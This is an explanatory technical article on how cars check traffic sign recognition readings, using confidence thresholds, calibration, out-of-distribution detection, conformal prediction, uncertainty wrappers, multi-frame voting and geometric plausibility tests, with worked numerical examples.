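# Runtime checks on traffic sign recognition: confidence thresholds, sign databases and maps

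## How a car reads road signs and where a check fits in

Traffic sign recognition software finds road signs in camera images and identifies each one. Menon (2026) describes the usual arrangement in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. A camera behind the windscreen, near the inside mirror, scans the road ahead, and the car shows the result on the instrument panel, the central screen or a head-up display. Some cars also pass the result to the cruise control, and a self-driving car has to act on it.

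Sign recognition software makes mistakes, so a manufacturer can add a second layer that checks each result before the car uses it. This layer can use information that is not in the camera image, such as a map or a stored list of the signs that exist in a country.

### From image to reading

Detection finds the parts of an image that contain a sign and draws a box around each. Classification then determines which sign is in the box. One network can do both jobs at once, as in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026). *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) separates them, on the grounds that single-network designs often give up accuracy for speed. Its detector locates the sign, and a small classifier then sorts a sharper crop of it into one of 35 classes. Either design can locate a sign correctly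 but label it wrong.

A car films continuously, so the same sign appears in many frames. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) presents a recognition system built for a small in-car computer. The detector runs on every third frame, and a tracker links the boxes that belong to one physical sign. The software widens each box by 20 per cent on every side so that the crop includes some surroundings. A classifier with 41 classes labels the crop, and a last stage compares the sign's five most recent labels and picks one. A reading is the classifier's answer for one physical sign, such as "speed limit 80".

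With the reading comes a confidence score between 0 and 1. The classifier first computes a raw number z for every class it has. A function called softmax then turns those numbers into shares that add up to 1:

share of class c = exp(z_c) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k)

A classifier with only three classes might compute 5.0 for "80", 2.3 for "30" and 0.5 for "50". The exponentials are 148.4, 10.0 and 1.6, which add up to 160.0. Dividing each by the total gives 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. The largest share belongs to "80", so the reading is 80, with a score of 0.93.

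### Four errors, and why the score does not expose them

Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, a page from an owner's manual, warns of three kinds of error at this stage. The car may misread a sign and show a limit higher or lower than the real one, for example because the figures are blurred. It may miss a sign because of low sun, a dirty windscreen or a branch in the way. It may also display a ghost sign, one that does not exist, after the camera has picked up something of similar shape or colour. Nissan's manual for the Juke gives the example of speed stickers on the backs of buses and trucks, and Mishra and colleagues had trouble with roadside advertisements.

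In the remaining type of error, the camera software correctly reads a real sign, but the sign does not apply to this car. Honda mentions speed limits posted at an exit or on a side road. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) add signs on frontage roads, the local roads that run beside a highway.

How often these errors appear depends heavily on the test. Lazar and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker Qualcomm, combined a camera with lidar, a laser scanner, and report that their system missed 0.49 per cent of signs across 221,068 driving sequences. On a separate set of scenes chosen for their difficulty, the system found 74 per cent of the signs, and 29 per cent of the boxes it drew did not match a real sign closely enough to count. Mishra and colleagues took three published recognition models that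 did well on still photographs and ran them on the night-time Indian road videos from which the photographs came. All three lost between 20 and 30 percentage points on a standard detection score. One of them labelled 89.7 per cent of signs correctly in the photographs but 72.9 per cent in the video. The photo set excluded frames with severe glare or blur, which a moving car cannot discard.

The confidence score sometimes reveals these errors, but not reliably. The softmax scores add up to 1 whatever is in the crop, so even when a sign belongs to none of the classifier's classes, the full total is divided among those classes. Mishra and colleagues tested this on a video containing unfamiliar signs and familiar ones in unusual forms. Accuracy fell to 37 per cent, against 75 per cent in dense city traffic, and the main failure was a confident wrong label on a sign of unknown type. Even on familiar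 signs, deep learning models tend to produce scores higher than their accuracy warrants, as Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues point out in *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*.

A more basic problem is that the score comes from the same network and pixels as the reading, so mud that makes a 3 look like an 8 affects both. A missed sign produces no score. A sign on an exit lane may be read correctly and score highly even when the car is staying on the main road, because the score doesn't depend on which road the sign applies to.

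### The check layer

Schmidt and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center work on drones, where regulators already recommend that an independent system monitor the output of such models during flight. Their proposed monitor compares what the camera software reports with map data and assigns the report a plausibility value. The monitor is a concept for aircraft, and cars have different maps and signs, but in cars too the check should rely on something that does not fail together with the camera. A modest version is already in use in Toyota's Hiace van, whose manual describes a no-entry warning that sounds when the camera has recognised the sign and the navigation map also places the van in a no-entry area.

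A fuller check layer for road signs receives the reading and its score, the sign's position in successive frames, and the vehicle's position and direction of travel. It compares these with a stored sign catalogue (the signs and values that exist in a country), action table (what the vehicle must do for each sign) and map.

The check can then accept the reading and pass it on, reject it, hold it briefly while more frames arrive, or substitute another value, typically the one in the map. Holding the reading has little downside only while the sign is still in view. In the road trial by Mishra and colleagues, the detector ran about five times a second, and they estimated that a typical sign stays visible for two to three seconds at 71 km/h. That gives the detector about ten to fifteen chances to read the sign before the car passes it.

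The check layer also makes errors. A false alarm occurs when it rejects or flags a correct reading. A missed detection occurs when it accepts a wrong reading, including a ghost sign or a sign meant for another road, since the car should use neither. In technical papers, though, "missed detection" often means that the detector overlooked an object, which is called a missed sign in the table below.

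| Where the error arises | Error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Misreading | A 60 sign produces the reading 80 |
| Camera software | Missed sign | A 60 sign produces no reading |
| Camera software | Ghost sign | A sticker on a truck produces the reading 80 |
| Camera software | Sign that does not apply | A 60 sign on the exit lane produces the reading 60 for a car staying on the motorway |
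| Check layer | False alarm | The reading 60 is correct, and the layer rejects or flags it |
| Check layer | Missed detection | The reading 80 is wrong, and the layer accepts it |

When the camera misses a sign, the check layer makes neither of its errors, because it has no reading to accept or reject. It can at most flag that the map has a sign where the camera found none. Reducing one error also tends to increase the other. A layer that rejected every reading would never commit a missed detection, but it would be useless in a car because it would also reject every correct reading, so both error rates matter.

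### What hangs on a wrong reading

If the car only displays the limit, the driver can disregard a wrong reading. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the system mandatory in new EU cars that shows the speed limit and warns or slows a speeding driver, often works this way. The harm is then mostly lost trust, because a driver who has learnt to ignore the display will also ignore it when it is right. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the British testing body Thatcham Research found one model, the MG ZS, displaying the wrong limit one time in four.

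Cruise control removes some of that protection. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) describes a Ford system that slows the car when it reads a limit below the speed the driver has set, and returns to the set speed after a new sign. As described, the system could not exceed the driver's set speed because of a false 80, but it could end a slowdown for a real 30 sign too early. A false 30 on a motorway would slow the car with traffic close behind.

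A self-driving car can set its speed from a sign reading it has accepted. At 80 km/h, a car has about seven times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct the speed.

Tesla's supervised driving system lies in between, as it does most of the driving but requires the driver to pay strict attention. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the road-safety group Johanna.be drove it for about 400 km over three days in July. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. This was a small test by an advocacy group, and a study published by Tesla found that cars using the system do not speed excessively.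 If the group's account is right, the system read the signs correctly but lost the correct value at a later stage, so "misreads" in the headline is inaccurate.

### The Carlton and Eshete profile

The document by Carlton and Eshete sketches two ingredients of a check layer. It is dated December 2023, is numbered version 0.0 and is described in one place as a thesis. It is on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but it is not a NIST standard. NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and a profile applies that framework to one particular setting, according to NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023). NIST's *Use Cases* states that the institute does not validate or endorse any organization or its approach in the examples collected there.

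Carlton and Eshete recommend combining live sensor data with sign information loaded into the vehicle beforehand, for instance from the navigation system. They propose this against three risks: a tree or other object blocks the sign, the sign has fallen down, or users depend on the system so much that they fail to notice when it breaks. The first two are missed signs. For a wrongly identified sign, the profile advises watching the risk, which it rates a "moderate" 4 by adding a likelihood score of 1 ("unlikely") to an impact score of 3 ("major"). Using the stored information to catch misreadings therefore goes beyond the profile's explicit advice. The "unlikely" is a rating rather than a measured frequency, and Thatcham's result for the MG gives some reason to doubt it, although a wrong display can have causes other than a misreading.

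The other recommendation is to specify the action that the vehicle must take for every sign, and to document the behaviour expected in a particular situation. For example, the vehicle must halt at a stop sign and keep to the maximum speed shown on a speed limit sign. A record of these actions in a form that software can consult is an action table.

### Two cases

Two hypothetical cases show the problems a check layer must handle. In both, a car travelling at 50 km/h in a town comes to a 30 km/h speed limit sign.

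In case A, the sign has been there for years and the map has the correct speed limit, but the camera software misreads the sign as 80. In case B, a road crew has just put the sign up for roadworks. The camera software reads it correctly, but the map still has the old limit of 50.

| | Sign at the roadside | Reading | Confidence score | Limit in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 30 | 80 | 0.93 | 30 |
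| Case B | 30 (new, roadworks) | 30 | 0.93 | 50 |

A good check layer stops the 80 in case A and lets the 30 through in case B. It can't use the first column of figures, because its only evidence of the sign itself comes from the camera software. Both readings have the same score, and both disagree with the map. Always following the camera would let both through, and always following the map would stop both.

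## Testing the reading against a confidence threshold

The simplest test in a check layer accepts a reading if its confidence score reaches a set threshold. The score already comes with each reading, so the test takes one comparison and needs no map or extra sensor. The test's usefulness depends on what the score means, and softmax alone does not make the score a probability that the reading is correct.

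In the three-class example, softmax turned the raw outputs 5.0, 2.3 and 0.5 into shares of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01, and the largest share served as the score. Subtracting 2 from each output leaves the shares unchanged, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor. The score therefore depends only on the differences between the outputs, not on their overall level. A crop that resembles none of the three signs might produce weak outputs of 3.0, 0.3 and −1.5, and the reading would still be "80" with a score of 0.93.

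### What a threshold gains and what it costs

Suppose a manufacturer tests a classifier on 1,000 signs and it reads 874 correctly. The figures below are invented, with errors more common among readings with low confidence scores. The last column shows the total penalty, counting 1 point for every rejected reading and 20 for every wrong reading accepted.

| Threshold | Readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted (missed detections) | Error rate among accepted | Correct readings rejected (false alarms) | Total cost |
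|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 126 | 12.6% | 0 | 2,520 |
| 0.50 | 960 | 96 | 10.0% | 10 | 1,960 |
| 0.80 | 880 | 56 | 6.4% | 50 | 1,240 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 20 | 2.9% | 194 | 700 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 482 | 760 |

A threshold of 0.95 rejects 106 of the 126 errors, along with 194 correct readings. Raising it to 0.99 rejects only 12 more errors but another 288 correct readings, so the total penalty rises again.

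The best threshold follows from the two costs. Let p be the probability that a reading is correct. Accepting it costs nothing if it is right and the full cost of an error if it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − p) × cost of an error. Rejecting it costs a fixed amount either way. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − p) × cost of an error ≤ cost of rejecting

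and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 − (cost of rejecting / cost of an error).

If rejecting a reading carries a penalty of 1 and accepting a wrong one carries a penalty of 20, the confidence threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Raising the error penalty to 100 raises the threshold to 0.99. The rejection penalty can be lower while the sign is still far off, because another frame will follow. If it falls to 0.1 and the error penalty is 20, the threshold is 0.995. Using a single penalty for all errors is a simplification, since some confusions are more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades them by severity.

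Mishra and colleagues use a much lower figure in their in-car system, which locks a sign's label once at least three of the five latest classified frames agree on it and the average score of those frames exceeds 0.60. They picked this value by trial on their video of dense city traffic. If they had derived it by weighing errors against rejections, it would imply that an error is only two and a half times as bad as a rejection. The test is also less strict than an acceptance threshold, because a label that falls short can still appear in the output provisionally, and locking only makes a label harder to change afterwards.

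### When a score of 0.95 means 95 per cent

The cost rule needs a probability, and the check layer has only a score. The two agree if the classifier is calibrated, so that 90 per cent of the readings with a score of 0.90 are correct, and likewise for every other score. In the invented test they diverge, most of all at the lower end:

| Score | Readings | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
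| 0.99 to 1 | 400 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 300 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Below 0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It weights the gap in each group by the group's share of all readings and adds up the results:

ECE = sum over groups of (readings in group / all readings) × |share correct − average score|

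Here that is 0.4 × 0.015 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.15 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.045, so the scores are off by 4.5 percentage points on average.

Because the ECE is an average, it can stay low while the threshold fails for a particular sign. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), which uses the measure on images of galaxies, warns that it hides local errors. Of the 300 readings between 0.95 and 0.99, 288 are correct. Thirty of the 300 might be readings of "80", with only 24 correct, while 264 of the other 270 are correct. The group's gap would still be 0.01 and the ECE would not change. Yet one in five of those "80" readings would be wrong, so accepting one would have an average cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4, four times the cost of rejecting it. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) computes the ECE over 15 groups of equal width and adds a second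 measure that treats each class separately. The second measure would be more useful for road signs, provided there are enough test images of each sign.

When scores are consistently too high, a common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by the same number T before softmax. With T = 2, the outputs 5.0, 2.3 and 0.5 become 2.5, 1.15 and 0.25. Their exponentials are 12.2, 3.2 and 1.3, which give shares of 0.73, 0.19 and 0.08. The score for "80" falls from 0.93 to 0.73 but is still the largest. Temperature scaling never changes which sign ranks first, so it cannot correct a misreading.

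Engineers choose T by finding the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled images kept out of training. For each image this is −ln(share of the correct class), which rises steeply as that share approaches zero. Suppose the classifier produces the outputs above for ten signs, of which seven are 80 signs and three are 30 signs. Without scaling, the average is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 2.78 = 0.89. With T = 2 it falls to 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.66 = 0.72, so T = 2 is the better choice. It also brings the score for the 80 class close to 70 per cent, the true proportion of 80 signs.

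Corrections of this kind help in driving software. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that detectors that locate objects around a car in three dimensions were overconfident before recalibration and less so afterwards. But the correction suits only conditions similar to those in the images used to fit it. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) simulates a failure by training a classifier on 40,000 pictures without any birds or planes, then introducing both after deployment. The paper proposes a running chart that raises an alarm when forecasts no longer match outcomes. Such a chart would be difficult to keep in a car, because there is seldom confirmation of whether a reading was right.

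### Signs the classifier never learned

The equivalent on the road is a sign, or something that looks like one, that is not on the classifier's list. In Mishra and colleagues' video of unfamiliar signs, the classifier labelled two large direction boards of an unusual design "direction" with scores of 0.50 and 0.52, too low for the system to lock the label. It gave the same label to a decorative blue board with writing on it, with a score of 0.89. If later frames had similar scores, the system would lock this wrong label, and a rival label would then need an average score above 0.94 to replace it.

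Raising the threshold would help little. In the example frames that Mishra and colleagues describe, correctly labelled signs scored between 0.80 and 0.95 in dense traffic and between 0.85 and 0.93 in rain. These frames were selected, so they are weak evidence of how common each score is, but a threshold high enough to reject the decorative board would also have rejected many of the correct readings.

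The board scored so high because it had a blue background, white text and roughly the proportions of a direction sign. These features were enough to distinguish direction signs from the other classes in training, so the classifier did not have to learn how direction signs differ from decorations. Its raw output for "direction" was therefore much higher than for any other class, and softmax gave that class a large share of the probability. A deliberately altered sign can also score high.

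Published tests of unfamiliar-input detection give more encouraging results. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) trained classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has about 40,000 images in 43 classes. They then mixed in unfamiliar images and measured how well several scores distinguished them from familiar ones. One measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The other, FPR95, is the error rate on one group when the detector handles 95 per cent of the other group correctly.

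| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 98.96% | 3.04% |
| Energy score, from the raw outputs | 99.05% | 3.58% |
| Ensemble of several networks | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Ensemble plus rules on colour and shape | 99.89% | 0.54% |
| The same, with unfamiliar images added in training | 99.95% | 0.13% |

The energy score keeps the overall level of the network's outputs, which softmax discards, so it would distinguish the two crops at the start of this section. It brought no clear improvement in this test. The ensemble did, but running several networks on every frame takes a lot of computation. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) reduces the computation by running a different network on each successive frame of the same sign, and reports that this keeps most of the benefit. The networks must also be separate. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier let theirs share the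 part that extracts features from the image, the ensemble's FPR95 rose from 0.86 to 3.28 per cent.

These results probably overstate how well all the methods work. The unfamiliar images were random noise and pictures of scenes, everyday objects, plants and animals, and a living room is much easier to tell from a speed limit sign than another road sign is. *Open Horizons* (2025) used a harder test, though not on traffic signs, in which the unknown items belonged to new classes. With the largest softmax share as the score, ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached an AUROC of only 60.05 per cent. At a setting that rejected 95 per cent of the unknown items, it also rejected 87 per cent of the known ones. The stronger CLIP network reached 84.47 per cent and still rejected 40 per cent of the known items. Mishra and colleagues also use a ResNet-50, trained on signs, and its 37 per cent accuracy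 on the unfamiliar video is more consistent with the poorer results in *Open Horizons*.

### A class for rejects

One solution is to give the classifier an extra class for everything that is not a sign on its list. If the three-class example had a fourth output for "reject" with a value of 6.0, its exponential would be 403.4 and the total would rise from 160.0 to 563.5. "Reject" would then get a share of 0.72, and the share of "80" would fall from 0.93 to 0.26. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) applies this idea to recognising human actions in video, under the name "garbage class", and rejects an input whenever that class has the highest probability, so no threshold is necessary.

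FEV's *Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), a brochure from an engineering company, describes a commercial sign recognition system with a "rejection" class, a confidence threshold and additional rules, but gives no figures for how well they work.

The system by Mishra and colleagues can also output "unknown". It correctly gave that label to a direction board outside its list, with a score of 0.91, and to a brake light smeared by raindrops on the lens, with a score of 0.83. The paper explains the label in several ways. According to some passages, the classifier rejects the nearest match; according to others, the later stage withholds a label for lack of consistent evidence. A separate rule relabels small advertisements as unknown. Scores as high as 0.91 suggest that the network learned "unknown" as a class in training, although the paper also says that the classifier cannot reliably abstain.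 In any system with such a class, the check layer must examine the label before the score, because a score of 0.91 for "unknown" is a strong reason to reject the reading.

A reject class depends on the examples developers collect for it. They can include advertisements, truck stickers and foreign signs, but not everything that might appear beside a road. Some objects, such as the decorative blue board, can also resemble a real class more closely than they resemble the rejects.

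### Conformal prediction

Another approach lets the software return several possible signs when it cannot identify one with enough confidence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method that produces sets of answers that contain the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90 per cent. The method works with any trained network.

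In *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) used the German sign images to test a method that assigns each image a set of possible labels. For each candidate label, the method finds the training images most similar to the new image and counts how many have a different label. A high count means the candidate fits poorly. The method then calculates the candidate's p-value, which is the share of images in a calibration set (labelled images not used in training) that fit their own labels as badly or worse. The set of possible labels includes every candidate whose p-value is above a chosen error rate ε.

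Suppose "80" has a p-value of 0.12, "30" has 0.03 and "50" has 0.001. With ε = 0.05, the set contains only "80". With ε = 0.01, it also contains "30", because guaranteeing a lower error rate requires a larger set. With ε = 0.20, the set is empty. Boursinos and Koutsoukos act only on a set with exactly one label and otherwise take another frame from the camera. In a check layer, this would mean holding the reading.

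They set ε to 0.017, the smallest value that left no set with several labels on their validation images. On individual images drawn at random, the error rate was 1.7 per cent, as guaranteed. On complete sequences of a car approaching a sign, it was 5.6 per cent. They attribute the higher rate to the guarantee's assumption that images are independent, since successive frames of one sign are not. The way they divided the data may also have contributed. The random test images came from the same sequences as the training images, so the training set contained near-copies of them, whereas the test sequences showed signs that were absent from training. A car on a new road also encounters signs that were absent from training, so 5.6 per cent is the more relevant figure.

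Requiring several identical answers in a row lowered the error rate at most settings but delayed decisions. With ε below 0.003, the system never reached a decision.

The guarantee is also an average over all signs, so the method can meet it while getting rare signs wrong much more often than frequent, easy ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee may fail when conditions differ from those in the calibration data. If a sign is not on the classifier's list, no prediction set can contain the correct answer.

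### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, treat the classifier as a black box and estimate the risk of a wrong reading from the circumstances in which it is working. Kläs and Sembach introduced this method, called an uncertainty wrapper, in 2019 and used traffic signs to illustrate it.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the wrapper works. Sensors or small auxiliary models measure conditions that affect the image, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these conditions, sorts past readings into groups with similar error rates. Developers then run fresh, representative data through the tree, count the errors in each group, and use the count to calculate an upper limit on the group's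 error rate at a chosen confidence level. The wrapper separately checks whether the car is inside the area for which the classifier was built, for example using GPS.

The upper limit on the error rate accounts for the uncertainty in small samples. If a group contains 1,000 readings and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 1 per cent, but the exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 2.4 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. A group of 200 readings with no errors still has a limit of 3.4 per cent.

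Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, give an example in which a network reads "speed limit 50" in three situations. Each time, a wrapper estimates an upper limit on the risk of error, at 99.99 per cent confidence. In dry weather in Germany, the wrapper puts the risk below 0.2 per cent. With 7 mm of rain an hour, the limit rises to 1.7 per cent. At coordinates in New York, outside the intended area, it is 100 per cent, so the wrapper gives no guarantee. If an error is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the check layer can tolerate a risk of 5 per cent and accepts both German readings. If an error is 100 times as bad, the layer can tolerate 1 per cent and accepts only the dry-weather reading.

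Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) ran a larger trial in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They took 1,307 image series from the German benchmark and added artificial rain, haze, darkness, glare, dirt and blur, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. The classifier misread 7.89 per cent of the test images. Their wrapper also used the history of each sign, such as how many earlier frames agreed with the current answer. In 65.9 per cent of cases, it could guarantee an error risk of at most 0.72 per cent, at 99.9 per cent confidence. That is low enough to accept the reading even if an error is 138 times as harmful as a rejection. The lowest risk level for a wrapper without the history was more than twice as high, and it reached that level in only about half as many cases.

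The guarantee depends on how well the calibration data represent real driving. The calibration images came from 392 filmed series, each of which the researchers altered in 28 ways. If the calculation counts every altered image as an independent trial, it overstates the amount of evidence. The weather was also simulated. Every test image lay inside the intended area, so the study did not test the GPS check. Gerber and colleagues point out that the estimate can also jump when a measurement crosses a boundary in the tree, such as when the distance to an object grows from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. In their pedestrian detection tests, smoother alternatives were harder to interpret and slower to run.

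A wrapper suits an accept-or-reject decision better than a conformal set because it estimates the uncertainty of a single reading. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two and found the wrapper more reliable for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to rate. All four researchers belong to Fraunhofer IESE, the institute that developed wrappers. The institute is now working to bring methods for describing and measuring uncertainty into an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, through a project described in its *UncertAInty*.

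### Cases A and B

In both cases the reading has a score of 0.93. If accepting a wrong reading is treated as 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 0.95 and the layer rejects both readings. This stops the false 80 in case A, but it is a false alarm in case B, where the new 30 sign was read correctly. With a threshold of 0.90, both readings pass, and the car in case A receives a limit of 80 km/h on a 30 km/h street. No threshold can reject the reading in case A and accept the one in case B, because their scores are the same.

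Calibrating the scores does not help either, because even with perfect calibration, 7 out of 100 readings with a score of 0.93 would be wrong, and you could not tell from the scores which ones. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would lower the score for 80 in case A to 0.73. It would also lower the score for 30 in case B to 0.73 if the classifier's outputs were the same with the two signs swapped.

A wrapper could separate the two cases if their circumstances differed. If dirt on the lens caused the misreading in case A and the wrapper measured dirt, it would estimate a higher risk for that reading alone. But if both cars had clean lenses and drove in the same weather, the decision tree could easily put both readings in the same group, with the same estimated risk.

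## Combining frames and checking where the sign stands

A confidence threshold tests one score, but a car's camera records each sign in many frames as it passes. The classifier may label a sign 30 in one frame and 80 in the next, so the software has to settle on one reading before the check layer can test it. The frames also show how large the sign is, where it stands and how it moves through the image. In a close crop, a speed sticker on a truck can look exactly like a speed limit sign, but the sticker is usually smaller and lower, and it moves with the truck.

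### Voting over a sliding window

The simplest way to combine frames is a majority vote. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (Sabouri Dodaran, Taheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tenth-scale self-driving car built at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. The team had few labelled images of miniature signs, and the classifier's labels flickered from frame to frame. Their software therefore keeps the five latest labels and outputs any label that appears at least three times, or "Null" if none does. At the car's 30 frames a second, five frames take a sixth of a second.

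Suppose each frame has a 10 per cent chance of a wrong label, and an error in one frame makes an error in the next no more likely. The chance that at least three of the five labels are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086.

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four wrong frames. The vote cuts the error rate from 10 to 0.86 per cent, even if all the wrong frames give the same label. If each wrong frame is equally likely to give "80" or "50", one of those labels wins a majority 0.23 per cent of the time, and the output is "Null" another 0.63 per cent of the time.

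If the errors are fully correlated, the five labels are either all right or all wrong, so the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single frame.

### Why frames of one sign err together

Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of software that gets an oncoming car's position wrong several times in a row. The errors can be treated as independent if rain or snow disturbs the measurement, but the problem recurs every time if the car's surface reflects badly. Similarly, a raindrop may spoil one frame of a traffic sign, while mud on the sign's numbers or a dirty lens spoils every frame.

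Real errors are a mixture of lasting and random ones. Suppose 5 per cent of signs have a lasting defect that makes every frame wrong, and on the remaining signs 5.3 per cent of frames are wrong at random. The overall error rate per frame is again 10 per cent. The vote removes nearly all the random errors and none of the lasting ones, which leaves an error rate of 5.1 per cent. A longer window would barely help, because the rate cannot fall below 5 per cent.

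Groß and colleagues measured the effect of combining frames in a trial with German signs and simulated weather. A majority vote over all frames so far, with ties going to the latest label, lowered the error rate from 7.89 per cent for single frames to 5.57 per cent on average and 3.69 per cent at the tenth frame. The drop at the tenth frame is partly due to the sign being larger by then. If the errors had been independent, a ten-frame vote would have been wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Some of the correlation between errors came from the simulation, which kept most conditions, such as dirt and haze, constant throughout each approach, but dirt on a lens also persists between frames on a real road.

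This also affects how a check layer may combine risks. Multiplying five risks of 10 per cent gives one in 100,000, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Groß and colleagues tried multiplying and found the estimates far too optimistic. Taking the highest risk in the series was safer but usually overstated the danger.

### Hysteresis

A plain majority vote can still flicker. If the labels alternate between 30 and 80, the majority among the latest five changes with every frame. Hysteresis prevents this by requiring more evidence to change an accepted reading than to keep it. The lock in Mishra and colleagues' system works this way. Sabouri Dodaran and colleagues call their buffer a "hysteresis loop", but its formula applies the same threshold to old and new labels, so it is an ordinary majority vote.

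A rule can accept a first reading when three out of five labels match, but require four matching labels to replace it. If each frame has an independent 10 per cent chance of error, raising the replacement threshold from three to four reduces the chance that five frames overturn a correct reading from 0.86 to 0.046 per cent. The alternating labels never overturn it, because neither value reaches four.

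The drawback is that a wrong first reading also lasts longer. Five new frames contain at least three correct labels 99.1 per cent of the time, but at least four only 91.9 per cent. At five frames a second, a correction that needs four correct labels instead of three takes at least 0.8 seconds instead of 0.6, and a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 3 metres in the extra time. First readings are also the least reliable, since the sign is still small in the image. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by starting the vote only once the sign has reached a minimum size.

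### Following one sign through the film

Any vote relies on the tracker to group the right boxes together. Lazar and colleagues measured what tracking gains and loses on their set of difficult scenes:

| Software | Real signs found | Boxes that match a real sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, frame by frame | 73% | 66% |
| With a standard tracker (OC-SORT) | 68% | 70% |
| With their tuned basic tracker | 71% | 71% |
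| The same, with gaps between detections filled in | 72% | 70% |
| The same, with a better model of the sign's motion | 74% | 71% |

The standard tracker discards boxes that appear only briefly. This removes noise, but also real signs that the detector picks up only intermittently. Filling the gaps between detections recovers some of these signs but can prolong a brief false detection. A sign moves slowly outwards in the image while it is far away and then quickly towards the edge, so a tracker that expects constant speed loses it. The last improvement came from accounting for this motion.

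### Size, distance and height

Once the software has followed a sign over several frames, the check layer can ask whether a real sign could be that size and in that place. An object's true width follows from its width in the image:

width in metres = width in pixels × distance in metres / focal length in pixels

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 0.6 m wide sign at 40 m and a 0.2 m wide sticker on a truck 13.3 m ahead both appear 30 pixels wide. Lazar and colleagues point out that a single camera image cannot distinguish the two. A laser scanner measures the distance directly, so the check layer can calculate that the sticker is 0.2 m wide and reject it as too small for a road sign.

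A car without a laser scanner can use its own movement to check where a sign stands. After the car has driven 10 m, the sign's image has grown from 30 to 40 pixels, while the image of a sticker on a parked truck has grown from 30 to 120. If the truck is travelling at the car's speed, the sticker stays at 30 pixels, whereas a roadside sign would look larger as the car approached.

The same geometry gives an object's height. An object 60 pixels above the horizon at 40 m is 60 × 40 / 2,000 = 1.2 m higher than the camera, or about 2.5 m above the road if the camera is 1.3 m up. This assumes a flat road. If the road climbs by 3 per cent, the ground at the sign is 1.2 m higher than at the car, and the estimate is wrong by that amount. The permitted height range must therefore be wide. A narrow range would also reject signs on overhead gantries. Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Road Sign Information*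 lists signs high above the road and signs on bends among those its system may fail to recognise, and a strict position rule would discard some of the readings the camera does get.

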